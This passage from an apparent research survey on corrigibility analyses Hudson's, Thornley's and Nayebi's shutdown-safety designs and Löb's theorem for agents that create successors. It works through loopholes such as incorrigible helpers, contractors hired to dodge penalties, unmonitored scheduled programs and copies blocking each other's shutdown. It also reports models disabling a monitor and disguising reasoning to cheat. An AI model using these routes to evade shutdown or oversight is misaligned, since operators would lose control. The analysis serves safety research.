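| Unplug the button, refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the button, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

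The AI leaves the button alone and stops when the operator asks. It has no reason to provoke a request, because it earns the bonus for being willing to stop, whether or not anyone asks.

The AI must really be able to refuse. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* (2025), Hudson's forum post about the method, compares this to replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button. Training can check the AI's predictions about refusals only if refusals sometimes happen. But the operators give up a button that forces the AI to stop, and depend on the AI having learned to want the bonus. Hudson says the AI has to refuse some updates during training to keep its predictions accurate, though he conjectures that such refusals could become vanishingly rare.

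This design avoids two weaknesses of earlier indifference methods. Holtman's correction works only if two estimates of the same future agree. This design uses a single estimate to set the reward for both refusing and accepting, so any error is the same for both and the AI still prefers to accept. The AI can also receive its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so the reward is already fixed by the time the AI could tamper with its own beliefs to make the future look better.

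Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even when updates failed to change its goal in any chosen set of situations. An agent with such a goal never does anything because it would avoid an update. Theorem 3.1 states that the transformed goal is corrigible whenever the original goal is "basic", meaning that it places no value on preventing updates for its own sake. The proof is short because every reward is already calculated as if the update had been refused, so whether an update would have worked makes no difference to the AI.

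The second part of the theorem is that, until the first update arrives, an AI with the new goal collects as much reward, measured by its original goal, as it would have by pursuing the original goal directly. This requires that the world doesn't react to which goal the AI has. If people treat corrigible agents differently, the guarantee no longer applies. But Hudson expects the difference to favour corrigible agents, because people will be more willing to cooperate with them.

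### The extension to created agents

A corrigible AI could still prefer an incorrigible helper for two reasons. A corrigible helper may take more resources to build, for example because it needs extra training. It may also achieve less, because people might change its goal halfway through the job.

Hudson deals with the second reason by letting the AI refuse updates to every agent it creates, every agent those create, and so on, as well as to itself. An update to a helper therefore needs approval from the helper and all its ancestors that are still running. The AI values each helper as though it will refuse all the updates, then earns a bonus for accepting them.

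For the first reason, there is a penalty. Let A_NRC be the set of actions that create an agent that isn't recursively corrigible. The penalty, δ_P, has to exceed the most that any action in this set could gain over any action outside it:

δ_P > max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) for every situation s, every a in A_NRC and every a′ outside it.

Designers can find a large enough penalty without knowing much about the world. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, no plan can be worth more than 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so a penalty of 101 is always enough.

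The construction builds a penalised goal, G_P, then applies the refusal trick to it to get the final goal, G_RC. Both goals have a discount factor of 0.

R_P(s, a) = Q(s, a) − δ_P · [a is in A_NRC]

R_RC(s, aᵢ) = Q_P(s, a₀) + δ · [i = 1]

Here Q_P is the value of an action under the penalised goal. Theorem 3.6 then makes two claims for every basic goal G:

- G_RC is recursively corrigible.
- If the world doesn't react to which goal the agent has, and π* is a best policy for G_P, then π′(a₁ | s) = π*(a₀ | s) + π*(a₁ | s) is a best policy for G_RC. Up to the first update, V_P(s, G_RC) = V_P(s, G_P), where V_P(s, X) is the penalised reward that an agent with goal X expects to collect from situation s.

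An agent with the final goal takes the actions that are best under the penalised goal, except that it always accepts updates. It scores as well on the penalised goal as an agent that pursues that goal directly.

### A worked example

Suppose the warehouse AI has three options. Working alone is worth 6. A corrigible helper is worth 10 if the AI refuses updates to it and 7 if those updates go through. An incorrigible helper is worth 9, because it takes some resources to build but nobody can change its goal. The penalty is 5 and the bonus is 0.1.

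| Option | Original goal, no power to refuse | New goal, refusing updates | New goal, accepting updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 6 | 6 | 6.1 |
| Build a corrigible helper | 7 | 10 | 10.1 |
| Build an incorrigible helper | 9 | 9 − 5 = 4 | 4.1 |

With the original goal and no power to refuse, the AI builds the incorrigible helper, but with the new goal it builds the corrigible one and accepts updates to it. The penalty is large enough to deter the AI from building the incorrigible helper, because that helper's biggest advantage over any alternative is 9 − 6 = 3. If people update the corrigible helper, the result is worth only 7 by the original goal, but the AI still earns 10.1.

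With these numbers, the power to refuse would alone make the AI choose the corrigible helper, since 10 is more than 9. So would the penalty alone, since 7 is more than 4. But an AI with only the penalty could still gain by keeping people from updating its helper. If distracting the operator lowered the AI's payoff by 1, the helper would be worth 9 instead of 7. If the updates made the helper worth 5, the AI would work alone.

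The penalty becomes necessary when a corrigible helper is worth less than an incorrigible one. If extra training lowered the value of a corrigible helper from 10 to 8, an AI with only the power to refuse would build the incorrigible one, worth 9. With the penalty, it would build the corrigible one instead.

Requiring every ancestor's approval also makes updates more likely to fail. Suppose each agent accepts 99% of requests, independently of the others. A helper ten generations down, with all its ancestors still running, needs eleven approvals, so an update succeeds about 90% of the time. Resending the request once raises this to about 99%. Resending doesn't help if one ancestor has a fault that makes it refuse everything, because that ancestor would block updates to all its descendants and refuse its own shutdown.

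The AI may also do best by accepting updates to some helpers and refusing others, for instance if an update would make one helper more capable. The reward then has to use the best combination of refusals, and with 30 helpers there are over a billion combinations. Hudson notes that this is no problem if all the helpers share a goal and receive the same updates.

### What the theorem takes for granted

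The proof that G_RC is recursively corrigible is only a few lines long. The penalty ensures that the agent never has a reason to take an action in A_NRC, and so never has a reason to create the wrong kind of agent. The proof therefore depends on which actions are in A_NRC, and Hudson takes that list as given. Defining A_NRC still involves the difficulty of defining a subagent.

The definition of "recursively corrigible" is also slightly ambiguous when a line of agents never ends. Suppose each agent in an endless line is corrigible and builds one successor. The definition allows us to call all of them recursively corrigible or none of them. They all qualify if we check the line one generation at a time, but the designers would have to specify this.

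A gap in the list matters most when the AI has much to gain from using it. Suppose nobody had put hiring on the list, and the AI could hire a contractor to build the incorrigible helper for 0.5. That option would be worth 8.5, so the AI would still prefer a corrigible helper worth 10. But if corrigible helpers were worth only 8, the AI would hire the contractor, and would pay up to 1 to do so. Raising the penalty from 5 to 5,000 would change nothing, because the penalty doesn't apply to hiring. Hudson notes in a footnote that the more performance an agent loses by avoiding the forbidden actions, the more it will spend to get around them on a technicality. Reducing the performance lost by building corrigible helpers therefore protects against gaps better than large penalties do.

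In the forum post, Hudson doubts that anyone will find a complete definition of an agent, but is more hopeful that a learning system could pick up the category from examples. He points out that wrongly treating some ordinary software as an incorrigible agent is fairly harmless, because the system loses only a little useful work. This is reasonable for an AI that isn't looking for exceptions. An AI that would gain from an exception is a harder test, because it searches for cases the examples didn't cover. Hudson expects this kind of problem to matter only once AI is moderately or strongly superhuman.

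The claim about performance is weaker than it sounds, because performance is measured against the penalised goal. If nobody can build a corrigible helper, the AI works alone for a value of 6 instead of building the incorrigible helper for 9. This loses a third of the original value, but it doesn't count as a loss in the theorem, because the incorrigible helper is worth only 4 under the penalised goal. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* has a clearer version of the theorem, which guarantees the original performance only if the best policy for the original goal wouldn't have created incorrigible agents. The post acknowledges that there may otherwise be a slight loss. Whether the loss is slight depends on the resources that corrigible helpers require.

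### Buttons that cost nothing to unplug

The transformation discourages the AI from blocking updates only if blocking them lowers its reward. If unplugging the button didn't affect the reward, unplugging it and leaving it alone would both earn 10.1 in the first example, and the AI might do either. If unplugging it raised the reward slightly by saving electricity, the AI would unplug it. Hudson acknowledges the case where the rewards are equal and advises designers to make sure that disrupting the channels lowers the reward. An AI that unplugs the button to save electricity still counts as corrigible by his definition, because it would do the same if updates had no effect on it.

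The definitions seem to leave a similar gap for helpers. The AI could give a helper a recursively corrigible goal and run it on a server with no connection to the button. The helper would accept an update, but none would reach it. Leaving out the connection saves work, and the AI gains nothing from including it, because it values every helper as though the helper will refuse updates. To prevent this, the designers would have to penalise the AI for building helpers that updates can't reach, as well as helpers with the wrong goals.

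The method also assumes that agents follow causal decision theory, which means they choose an action by what it will cause. This matters because the method relies on the AI ignoring everything after the present action, and an AI that saw its choice as part of a joint policy with its later selves might not do so. A reader of the forum post objected that language models can reason in other ways. Hudson agreed, but said that training probably selects against this. He added that developers could also train against it directly, though he worried that such training wouldn't be robust.

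Nayebi claims a comparable theorem for agents that create other agents. It allows for errors in learning and planning, whereas Theorem 3.6 describes agents that always choose the best action.

### Whether created agents belong in the problem

Hudson has also argued that corrigibility shouldn't cover created agents. In *Simplifying Corrigibility*, a forum post from 2024, he points out that a corrigible AI could do as much harm by starting a nuclear war or steering an asteroid into the Earth as by building a dangerous agent, and nobody calls those failures of corrigibility. He would rather have the AI's goal favour low-impact, reversible outcomes in general, which would rule out building a dangerous agent as well as other harmful acts. Only the lack of resistance to being changed would then need a special solution, because it is the one property that designers can't capture by ranking final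 states of the world.

A reader asked how anyone examining the universe in a hundred years could tell whether an AI had manipulated somebody in 2032. The same question applies to an incorrigible helper that did its work and then deleted itself. Hudson replied that nobody yet has the tools to make an AI's actions low-impact and reversible, but such tools could prevent manipulation while people worked on full alignment.

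Dividing the problem this way makes each part simpler, and it explains why the recursive version handles incorrigible helpers with a separate penalty. But it doesn't make the second part, favouring low-impact outcomes, any easier to solve. The obvious method is to penalise impact, and an agent can escape several impact penalties by building a subagent. A designer who takes created agents out of the definition of corrigibility therefore needs an impact measure that an agent can't evade by creating other agents.

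### The experiments

Hudson tested the basic transformation in two small grid worlds and on three language models. In the first grid world, an agent earned a reward of 32 for reaching a target, and its path crossed two tiles that each had a 90% chance of shutting it down. One tile represented a designated shutdown channel and the other an improper one. Each tile had a button that disabled it. The agent was supposed to disable the improper tile and accept shutdown from the designated one.

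Hudson compared five kinds of agent, each trained 64 times: an ordinary one, two that earned an extra reward of 2 or 128 for accepting shutdown, one that couldn't refuse, and one with the transformed goal. When both tiles were active, the transformed agent accepted shutdown in 89% of runs, about as often as the tile signalled shutdown. None of the others accepted in more than 10%. The agent that couldn't refuse disabled the designated tile in 62.5% of runs, which supports the argument that an agent that can't freely refuse shutdown will look for another way to avoid it. When the designated tile was switched off from the start, the transformed agent reached the target every time.

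The comparison with the other agents is less informative than it appears from these percentages. Since 128 is far more than 32, the agent with the large bonus should have learned to accept shutdown, but it did so in only 9% of runs, so it evidently hadn't learned to pursue its own reward well. The result shows that the transformed goal was easier to learn in this amount of training, not that the large bonus gave the agent the wrong incentive.

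In the second grid world, the agent earned a reward of 1 for each fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that made the agent pick only ripe fruit from then on. With fruit on 40% of the tiles, the transformed agent accepted an update in 98% of runs, compared with 88% for an agent with a large bonus for accepting. With fruit on 20% of the tiles, the figures were 95% and 74%. The agent that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit and picked about 0.5 per run, while the ordinary agent picked about 8.

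The revised paper added a test with the language models Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Each received 64 coding problems in which the tests contradicted the instructions, so a program could pass only by cheating. The prompt told the models to cheat and warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and block the code if it detected cheating. When Hudson also told them how to switch the monitor off, they switched it off in 73.4% of cases on average. GLM-5-Turbo always did, and GPT-OSS-120B did about a third of the time.

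He then replaced their goal with an instruction to think and write as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor". The average fell to 1.0%. The models still cheated about as often as before, and the monitor still caught nearly all of the cheating.

Most of that fall could be ordinary obedience, because the new prompt told the models not to disable the monitor. Hudson didn't include a prompt that simply forbade it, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The drop in disguised reasoning is more interesting. Kimi-K2.5 tried to disguise its reasoning in 46.6% of the cases where it cheated and could disable the monitor, but in only 0.2% under the new prompt, even though both prompts told it that disguise could help it avoid detection. An agent that acts as though it can evade correction at will should stop putting effort into other ways to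 evade it, as Kimi-K2.5 did. But the model was following a prompt that described the transformed goal, and it hadn't been trained on the transformed rewards.

No agent created another agent in any of the three experiments. The grid-world agents could only move and accept or refuse updates, and each language model wrote a program for a single problem. The power to refuse updates to descendants and the penalty for creating the wrong kind of agent are therefore untested, even in a small world where Hudson could have listed the forbidden actions by hand.

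## Passing safety on by copying

A perfect copy of a safe AI has the same goals as the original, so an AI that makes only perfect copies of itself should produce only safe helpers. Two recent proposals depend on this reasoning. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) argues that an AI will find it easy to copy itself and hard to make anything else as capable. Nayebi goes further and defines the command that starts a new agent so that the new agent always receives its maker's values.

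### Lives of the same length

Thornley wants an agent that doesn't care when people shut it down. Two theorems, one by Soares and colleagues and one from his own earlier work, suggest that such agents are rare, because under the theorems' conditions an agent is neutral only if the advantages of a shorter and a longer working life exactly balance. Suppose an AI has no preference between a short life and a longer one in which it makes more deliveries but wrecks a forklift. Any improvement to the long life, such as a cheaper forklift, makes the AI prefer it, and the AI may then resist shutdown. If the short life improves at all instead, the AI prefers that one and may try to get itself shut down.

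Both theorems assume that the agent's preferences are complete, which roughly means that any improvement breaks a tie. People's preferences often aren't like this. Thornley imagines someone who prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but has no preference between either one and pistachio. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

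He proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST-agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths, however much better one of them is.

In practice, an agent can rarely choose exactly when it will be shut down. Early and late shutdown are both possible whatever it does, and its actions only change the odds. Thornley therefore assumes that competent agents don't give anything up to change the odds among outcomes they have no preference between. For example, a customer who likes every flavour equally won't bribe the ice cream seller to rig the wheel that picks the flavour. It follows that a POST-agent never gives anything up to make early shutdown more or less likely, a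 property Thornley calls neutrality.

He illustrates it with an AI that wants only paperclips and can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting shutdown.

| Choice | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if it comes late | Chance that it comes late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because resisting gives 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing shutdown gives 1.2. A neutral agent compares the choices separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip instead of 0 in a short life and 3 instead of 2 in a long one, so the agent allows it. Thornley proves that a neutral agent never resists when resisting uses up resources it could have spent on its goal, and he thinks resisting nearly always does.

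*The shutdown problem*, an earlier forum post by Thornley, describes how to train such an agent. The designers give it less reward when it repeatedly chooses lives of the same length. The agent must be unable to see or remember its earlier choices, because otherwise it could alternate between lengths instead of learning to choose at random.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues tried a reward of this kind in 2026 on agents that collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button extends the game. Thorstad points out that they judge an agent's performance relative to the length of the game. This can hide a large loss. If the best short game yields 3 coins and the best long game yields 10, an agent that plays each half the time, always perfectly, gets the maximum score. But it collects 6.5 coins on average, while an agent that always played the long game perfectly would collect 10.

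An agent with incomplete preferences may also not keep them. Suppose someone prefers mint with chips to plain mint, but has no preference between pistachio and either one. He could swap mint with chips for pistachio, and then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than he started with. *Why Not Subagents?*, which uses "subagents" to mean parts of a single mind, argues that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make advance commitments that complete their preferences. An AI that rewrote itself in this way would have built a successor without the safety property.

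Thornley answers that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. Once it has given up the mint with chips, it refuses plain mint. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports this with theorems, countering John Wentworth and David Lorell's claim that such agents choose strategies strictly worse than an available alternative. This seems enough to show that an agent needn't complete its preferences. We would need experiments to find out whether a trained network would reliably stick to its plans.

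### The argument from copying

Thornley accepts that an agent may create others to work for it, and that those agents might resist shutdown. He thinks the danger is limited, for these reasons:

1. An AI can copy itself perfectly by copying a long list of numbers, and the copy will be neutral too.
2. To make a capable helper that isn't neutral, the AI would have to change those numbers so as to remove the neutrality and keep the abilities.
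3. This would probably require a training process, and the AI would then face an alignment problem of its own, because the new agent might not do what its maker wants.
4. People can watch for this kind of training, and train AIs not to do it, more easily than they can watch for every possible way of resisting shutdown.

He has added in discussion that a neutral agent won't give anything up to create helpers secretly, so people are likely to notice. He also concedes that it is hard to ensure agents always prefer shutdownable helpers.

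For an AI that makes only perfect copies of itself, the first step nearly proves that the copies inherit its safety. A copy has the same policy as the original, including the tendency to make only copies, so the property passes through any number of generations. But a policy covers many situations, and a copy may meet some that the original never did. A warehouse AI that is neutral whenever it can see its shutdown button might behave differently as a copy on a server that has no button. Copying also reproduces any faults in the original.

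### What neutrality leaves out

Neutrality concerns the agent's own shutdown, which limits what even a perfect copy can inherit. Suppose the warehouse AI and its copy each make 100 deliveries a day, and both want as many deliveries as possible, whoever makes them. The operator is about to shut the original down for good. The copy can prevent this by blocking the original's shutdown button, which takes as much work each day as 5 deliveries.

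If the copy blocks the button, the two AIs make 195 deliveries a day for as long as the copy runs. If it doesn't, the total is only 100 a day. Blocking is therefore better however long the copy runs, so the same reasoning that led the paperclip agent to accept shutdown leads the copy to protect the original. The original has the same reason to protect the copy, so each AI would let people switch it off but would try to stop them from switching off the other.

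An AI that wanted only the deliveries it made itself wouldn't do this, but it would also have little reason to create helpers. The designers could instead count a life as over only when the agent and all its descendants have stopped. Then neither the AI nor its helper would give up deliveries to keep the other running. This approach needs a definition of "descendant" and, like utility indifference, still wouldn't give the AI a reason to make its helpers stoppable. If adding a stop function means one fewer delivery however long the life lasts, a neutral AI leaves it out.

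A neutral AI won't sacrifice anything to hide a helper if the only risk is that people will shut down the AI itself. But if people would shut down the helper, the AI may be willing to make sacrifices to hide it, because hiding it protects the helper's deliveries.

### Helpers that are not copies

Scheduling forklifts with a full copy of a large model would be expensive, and a short program could do the job. That program would have no preferences about its own shutdown, neutral or otherwise. The AI could make it dangerous just by leaving out the stop function, which is less work than including one.

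For a harder job, the AI could rent another company's model or download one with public weights, without training anything. There is no reason to expect those models to be neutral. Thornley's second and third steps apply to an AI that starts from its own parameters, but much less to one that can use another developer's model.

A rented model might still not share the maker's goal. As in the earlier example of a computing budget, this risk would strongly deter the maker only if a bad helper would damage things that matter to the maker's goal. It may only weakly deter a program that makes deliveries on a rented server.

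Thornley's point about monitoring is stronger. Someone watching the warehouse AI might well notice it running a training process, because training takes a lot of computing power. But renting a model or writing a script looks much more like ordinary work.

### Tiny chances of surviving a shutdown

Hudson objects that Thornley's approach can reduce performance and doesn't ensure corrigibility, because the agent treats a very small probability of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. Hudson is objecting to a stronger version of neutrality, which Thornley needs to make his agents useful. Thornley roughly defines this version as maximising expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of life is.

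Suppose the operator has just pressed the shutdown button, which works 999,999 times in a million, and the AI has one minute left. It can park the forklifts safely, which is worth 1 if the shutdown works and nothing if it fails. Or it can start a new helper, which is worth 2 if the shutdown fails and nothing if it works. At the real odds, parking the forklifts is worth almost 1 and starting the helper is worth 0.000002. If the AI gives the two lengths equal weight, parking is worth 0.5 and starting the helper is worth 1, so it starts the helper.

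How much this matters depends on the weights. Thornley also compares his agents to an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect the probability of shutdown at each moment. Such an agent could still use realistic odds, and would then park the forklifts. But if a tidy shutdown did nothing for its goal, its choice would matter only in the one-in-a-million case, so it would start the helper under either set of weights.

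### Nayebi's five goals

In Nayebi's design, an assistant has five separate goals, and a new agent receives all five. The design doesn't rely on the AI finding it convenient to copy itself.

| Part | What it scores | Range |
|---|---|---|
| U₁, deference | +1 for waiting for a human's approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | −1 to 1 |
| U₂, switch access | A loss for changing the chance that the off switch works | −1 to 0 |
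| U₃, truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | −1 to 1 |
| U₄, caution | A loss for side effects, based on attainable utility preservation | −1 to 0 |
| U₅, the task | Ordinary usefulness | −B to B |

The assistant maximises a weighted sum, α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, with the largest weight on deference and the smallest on the task. Decreasing weights alone wouldn't give the first four goals strict priority, since a large gain on the task could outweigh a small loss on caution. Nayebi therefore also requires gaps between the weights:

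α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B / c) α₅

Here c is the size of the smallest nonzero caution penalty, and it is at most 1. With B = 1 and c = 0.5, the weights 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. Acting without approval then loses 20 points, because U₁ falls from 1 to −1. The assistant could gain at most 12 in return from truthfulness, 5 from caution and 2 from the task, or 19 in all. A lie loses 12 points and can gain at most 7. The smallest side effect loses 2.5 and can gain at most 2.

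The differences, 1, 5 and 0.5, are the design's safety margins, Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃. In general,

Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Δ₃ = cα₄ − 2Bα₅

According to Theorem 1, an assistant with these weights in a single-round game always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and keeps its side effects to a minimum. Within those limits, it does its task as well as it can. The proof is that any policy that sometimes breaks one of these rules would get a higher total score if the offending move were replaced with an acceptable one.

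Theorem 2 allows for errors in learning and planning, and gives the one-round bound on failure described earlier, K(ε₁ + 4ε₂). The factor K is 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃, which is 3.2 for the weights above. Doubling every weight would halve K but gain nothing, because a given mistake in learning one of the five goals would count twice as much.

Nayebi presents the five parts as a way around his theorem that no single reward function can meet all of the 2015 requirements. In the newest version, published in February 2026, he credits the gaps between the weights with avoiding that result. But the weighted sum is still one number per round, and the assistant maximises its discounted total, so it is the sort of agent the theorem describes. If the design does avoid the result, the reason is probably either what the parts reward, such as the act of waiting, or an environment where the assistant can't permanently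 replace its own rewards.

### Inheritance by definition

Only the version of the game with many rounds includes created agents. In it, the assistant can use a command called spawn to start a new process from source code, network weights or a prompt. The state of the world lists all running helpers. An assistant counts as corrigible only if every helper it spawns also shuts down on request, doesn't interfere with the switch and spawns only helpers that do the same.

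This is a good recursive definition, and Nayebi meets it by defining spawn so that every new agent inherits the five goals. He proves the base case of the induction, that the first agent behaves well, and stipulates the inductive step, that each agent passes its values on. Spawn can't produce an incorrigible helper, so the assistant never chooses between a corrigible helper and an incorrigible one. Theorem 3 covers the assistant's own actions. Its list of failures includes acting without approval or switching itself off, lying, and having avoidable side effects, but not creating a bad helper.

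The stipulation makes sense for software that the designers control. They could supply the only command that starts a new agent, and have it load the same five goals every time. But Nayebi leaves the choice of other actions to whoever applies the design, and his examples include "write". A warehouse AI could write a program that plans deliveries, save it, and arrange for a server to run it at midnight without using spawn.

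Of the three parts of the design that bear on such a program, deference offers the best protection, because the assistant needs approval to write the file as well as to spawn a helper. The human reviewer, who may be looking at thousands of lines, then has to recognise that the code meets the definition of a subagent and that it lacks a stop function.

Truthfulness helps the reviewer somewhat, since the assistant can't describe the program as harmless if it isn't. But Nayebi acknowledges that a truthful message can omit crucial information, and he relies on the caution goal to deal with this.

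But the caution goal covers only effects one step ahead, so it may not apply to a file that does nothing until midnight. Nayebi's 2026 version adds a penalty if the assistant's own values change, which covers an AI that rewrites itself but not one that writes a separate program. Designers could add a similar penalty for any helper on the list that lacks the five goals, but they would then need to make sure the list included the file that waits until midnight.

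The many-round game also can't represent the failure that first raised the problem, in which an AI stops while its helper carries on. Once either player chooses to switch off, the state of the world stays fixed, including any helpers. The 2026 version allows the surroundings to keep changing after a shutdown, but only in the one-round game.

Requiring approval also takes up people's time. An assistant that follows the design exactly waits for a human to approve every action, and so does every helper that inherits its goals. If ten helpers each act once a minute, people must make 600 decisions an hour. Helpers that need this much attention may save people very little work.

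### A discount factor below one tenth

Theorem 3 extends the bound on failure to many rounds, but only for assistants that heavily discount future rewards. An assistant that acts without approval loses at least Δ₁ in that round. The act might also increase the reward in every later round, so Nayebi has to make sure that these gains can't make up for the loss. He assumes the worst case, in which each later reward rises from its lowest possible value to its highest. This is a gain of at most 2B_max a round, where B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. With a discount factor of γ, the gains add up to at most 2B_max · γ/(1 − γ), and each of the three safety margins has to be larger than this total.

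The third margin makes this very restrictive:

1. Δ₃ is cα₄ − 2Bα₅ and c is at most 1, so Δ₃ is less than α₄.
2. α₂ and α₃ are both larger than α₄. By the first gap condition, α₁ is larger than α₃ + ½α₄, and so larger than 1.5α₄. Adding α₄ itself, B_max is more than 4.5α₄.
3. The condition therefore requires α₄ > 9α₄ · γ/(1 − γ), which means that 1 − γ > 9γ, or γ < 0.1.

The other margins lower the limit a little more. If α₁ is also large enough for Δ₁ to meet the condition, B_max rises and γ has to be below 1/11, or about 0.09. For the example weights of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1, γ has to be below about 0.008.

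In the proof in the November 2025 version, Nayebi gives a much higher limit. He says all three margins can meet the condition if γ is below 1/3, at least when c = 1, because the designers can raise α₄ until Δ₃ is large enough. He accounts for the effect of α₄ on B_max but overlooks that α₁, α₂ and α₃ have to stay above α₄ and so must rise with it. For larger γ, he suggests clipping the rewards to a fixed range. Clipping shrinks the possible later gains, but it also limits how much an assistant can lose in one round. If the range has width w, no margin can exceed w, while the later gains can reach w · γ/(1 − γ), so the condition can't hold once γ reaches one half. The theorem statement in the February 2026 version keeps the same condition on the margins.

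With a discount factor of 0.1, a reward three steps away counts for a thousandth of its value. At that setting, the car-factory agent described at the start had no reason to lobby against its button, even without a safety design. An assistant with the same discount factor would also rarely want a helper. A helper that brings in the same reward at every later step is worth only γ/(1 − γ), or one ninth, of a single step's reward today. It would be worth building only if it brought in, at every step, more than nine times the reward given up to build it. The theorem therefore applies mainly to assistants that have little use for created agents.

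The bound also weakens very quickly with the number of rounds, T:

Pr(failure) ≤ ε · (1/(Δ₁ − x) + 1/(Δ₂ − x) + 1/(Δ₃ − x)) · (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹)

where x is 2B_max · γ/(1 − γ) and ε combines the errors in learning and planning. The last factor is there because a mistake in a late round hardly lowers a short-sighted assistant's score, so a planner that is only slightly imperfect can make many of them. With γ = 0.05, the factor is 168,421 for five rounds and over 500 billion for ten. If the errors are exactly zero, the bound is zero too, and the theorem gives a real guarantee for very short-sighted assistants.

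The proof of this bound makes a small error by counting the possible later gains whether or not the assistant broke a rule. The error is easy to fix, because replacing a bad move changes later rounds only when there was a bad move to replace.

The theorem also bounds the gradual loss of human control, which Nayebi represents with a meter running from 0 to 1. As long as the assistant commits none of the listed failures, the chance that the meter passes a level λ within T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). Since λ can't usefully be more than 1, this bound is never below about 61%, even for one round, and for a hundred rounds it is above 99%.

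### Whether people come out ahead

The last part of Theorem 3 is meant to show that people are better off with the assistant than if they had switched it off at once. It uses g, the lowest expected usefulness of the assistant in any situation where it has broken no rule. Nayebi writes in both versions that the result is informative when g is at least B, the most the task can be worth in one round.

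But g is an average of values that are never more than B, so g can't exceed B. If g is less than B, the guaranteed benefit is negative even when the assistant makes no errors. If g equals B, the largest error that the formula allows is

(g − B) · C / (a positive number) = 0

where C is the discounted number of rounds. The guarantee therefore seems to hold only if every permitted situation is as useful as possible and the assistant learns and plans perfectly. This doesn't mean that the assistant would do harm, only that the theorem says almost nothing about whether it would help.

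The trouble is that the proof allows for the possibility that being switched off is worth B in every round, which no assistant can beat. If the designers know that being switched off is worth nothing to people, the same steps show that the assistant does at least as well as no assistant if its chance of failure is at most g/(g + B). With B = 1 and g = 0.5, a failure rate of up to one third would be acceptable. The designers would still have to get the chance of failure from the earlier bound, which limits the discount factor and doesn't count the program that runs at midnight.

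## Whether an agent can trust a successor more capable than itself

Nayebi's assistant must pass on its values because the command that creates agents doesn't allow anything else. An AI without that restriction must decide for itself whether a successor is fit to take over. Suppose the warehouse AI wants to hand its work to a successor that plans better than it does. It can't predict the successor's specific actions, so it needs a general argument that whatever the successor does will be acceptable.

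Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this situation in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a draft paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They call the need for a general argument the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. A property "tiles" if an agent with it will approve only successors that also have it, so the property repeats from one generation to the next like tiles across a floor.

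Demski and Garrabrant describe an easier and a harder version of the problem. In the easier version, an agent has to trust its own future selves to help with its goals. In the harder one, it has to build a trustworthy successor that is more intelligent than itself. The main theorems so far concern the easier version, which has also proved difficult.

### An agent that acts only on proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent has a goal and a proof system, T, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. It takes an action only if T proves that the action will meet the goal (or that nothing important will follow from it). Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003), which *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) discusses as earlier work, follows a similar rule. It rewrites its own code once an internal search finds a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile.

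Suppose the warehouse AI works this way, and its goal is that no forklift ever hits anyone. It wants to start a successor that uses the same T but runs on a faster computer and so finds proofs the AI would never find. Write Safe(b) for the claim that action b meets the goal, and □P for "T proves P". The AI can read the successor's code and prove that

successor does b → □Safe(b)

because the code makes the successor wait for a proof. Before it may start the successor, however, the AI needs to prove that

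successor does b → Safe(b)

for every action b. The natural way to close the gap is to prove □Safe(b) → Safe(b), which means that if T proves an action safe, it is safe. This looks like a formality, since the AI already relies on T for everything it does. But Löb's theorem gets in the way.

### Löb's theorem

In 1955, the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem about any proof system T that can handle ordinary arithmetic. If T proves □P → P, meaning "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P. T can therefore prove that its own proofs of a claim are reliable only if it can already prove the claim.

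Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved it. Mathematicians who trust T will accept that if T proves the conjecture, the conjecture is true. But T can't prove that conditional statement unless it can prove the conjecture. With "0 = 1" in place of the conjecture, the conditional is equivalent to the statement that T never proves 0 = 1, which is to say that T is consistent. So a consistent T can't prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* presents just before Löb's.

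The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T proves L, then P." It also uses three facts about T. Whatever T proves, T can prove that it proves. T can also prove this fact about itself. And T can prove that it draws the usual conclusions, so that if it proves "A implies B" and proves A, it proves B. Now assume that T proves □P → P. Then T proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → P), because that is what L says.
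2. □L → □(□L → P), by applying the first and third facts to line 1.
3. □L → (□□L → □P), by the third fact again.
4. □L → □□L, by the second fact.
5. □L → □P, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → P, from line 5 and the assumption.
7. L, because line 6 is exactly what L says.
8. □L, because T has just proved L.
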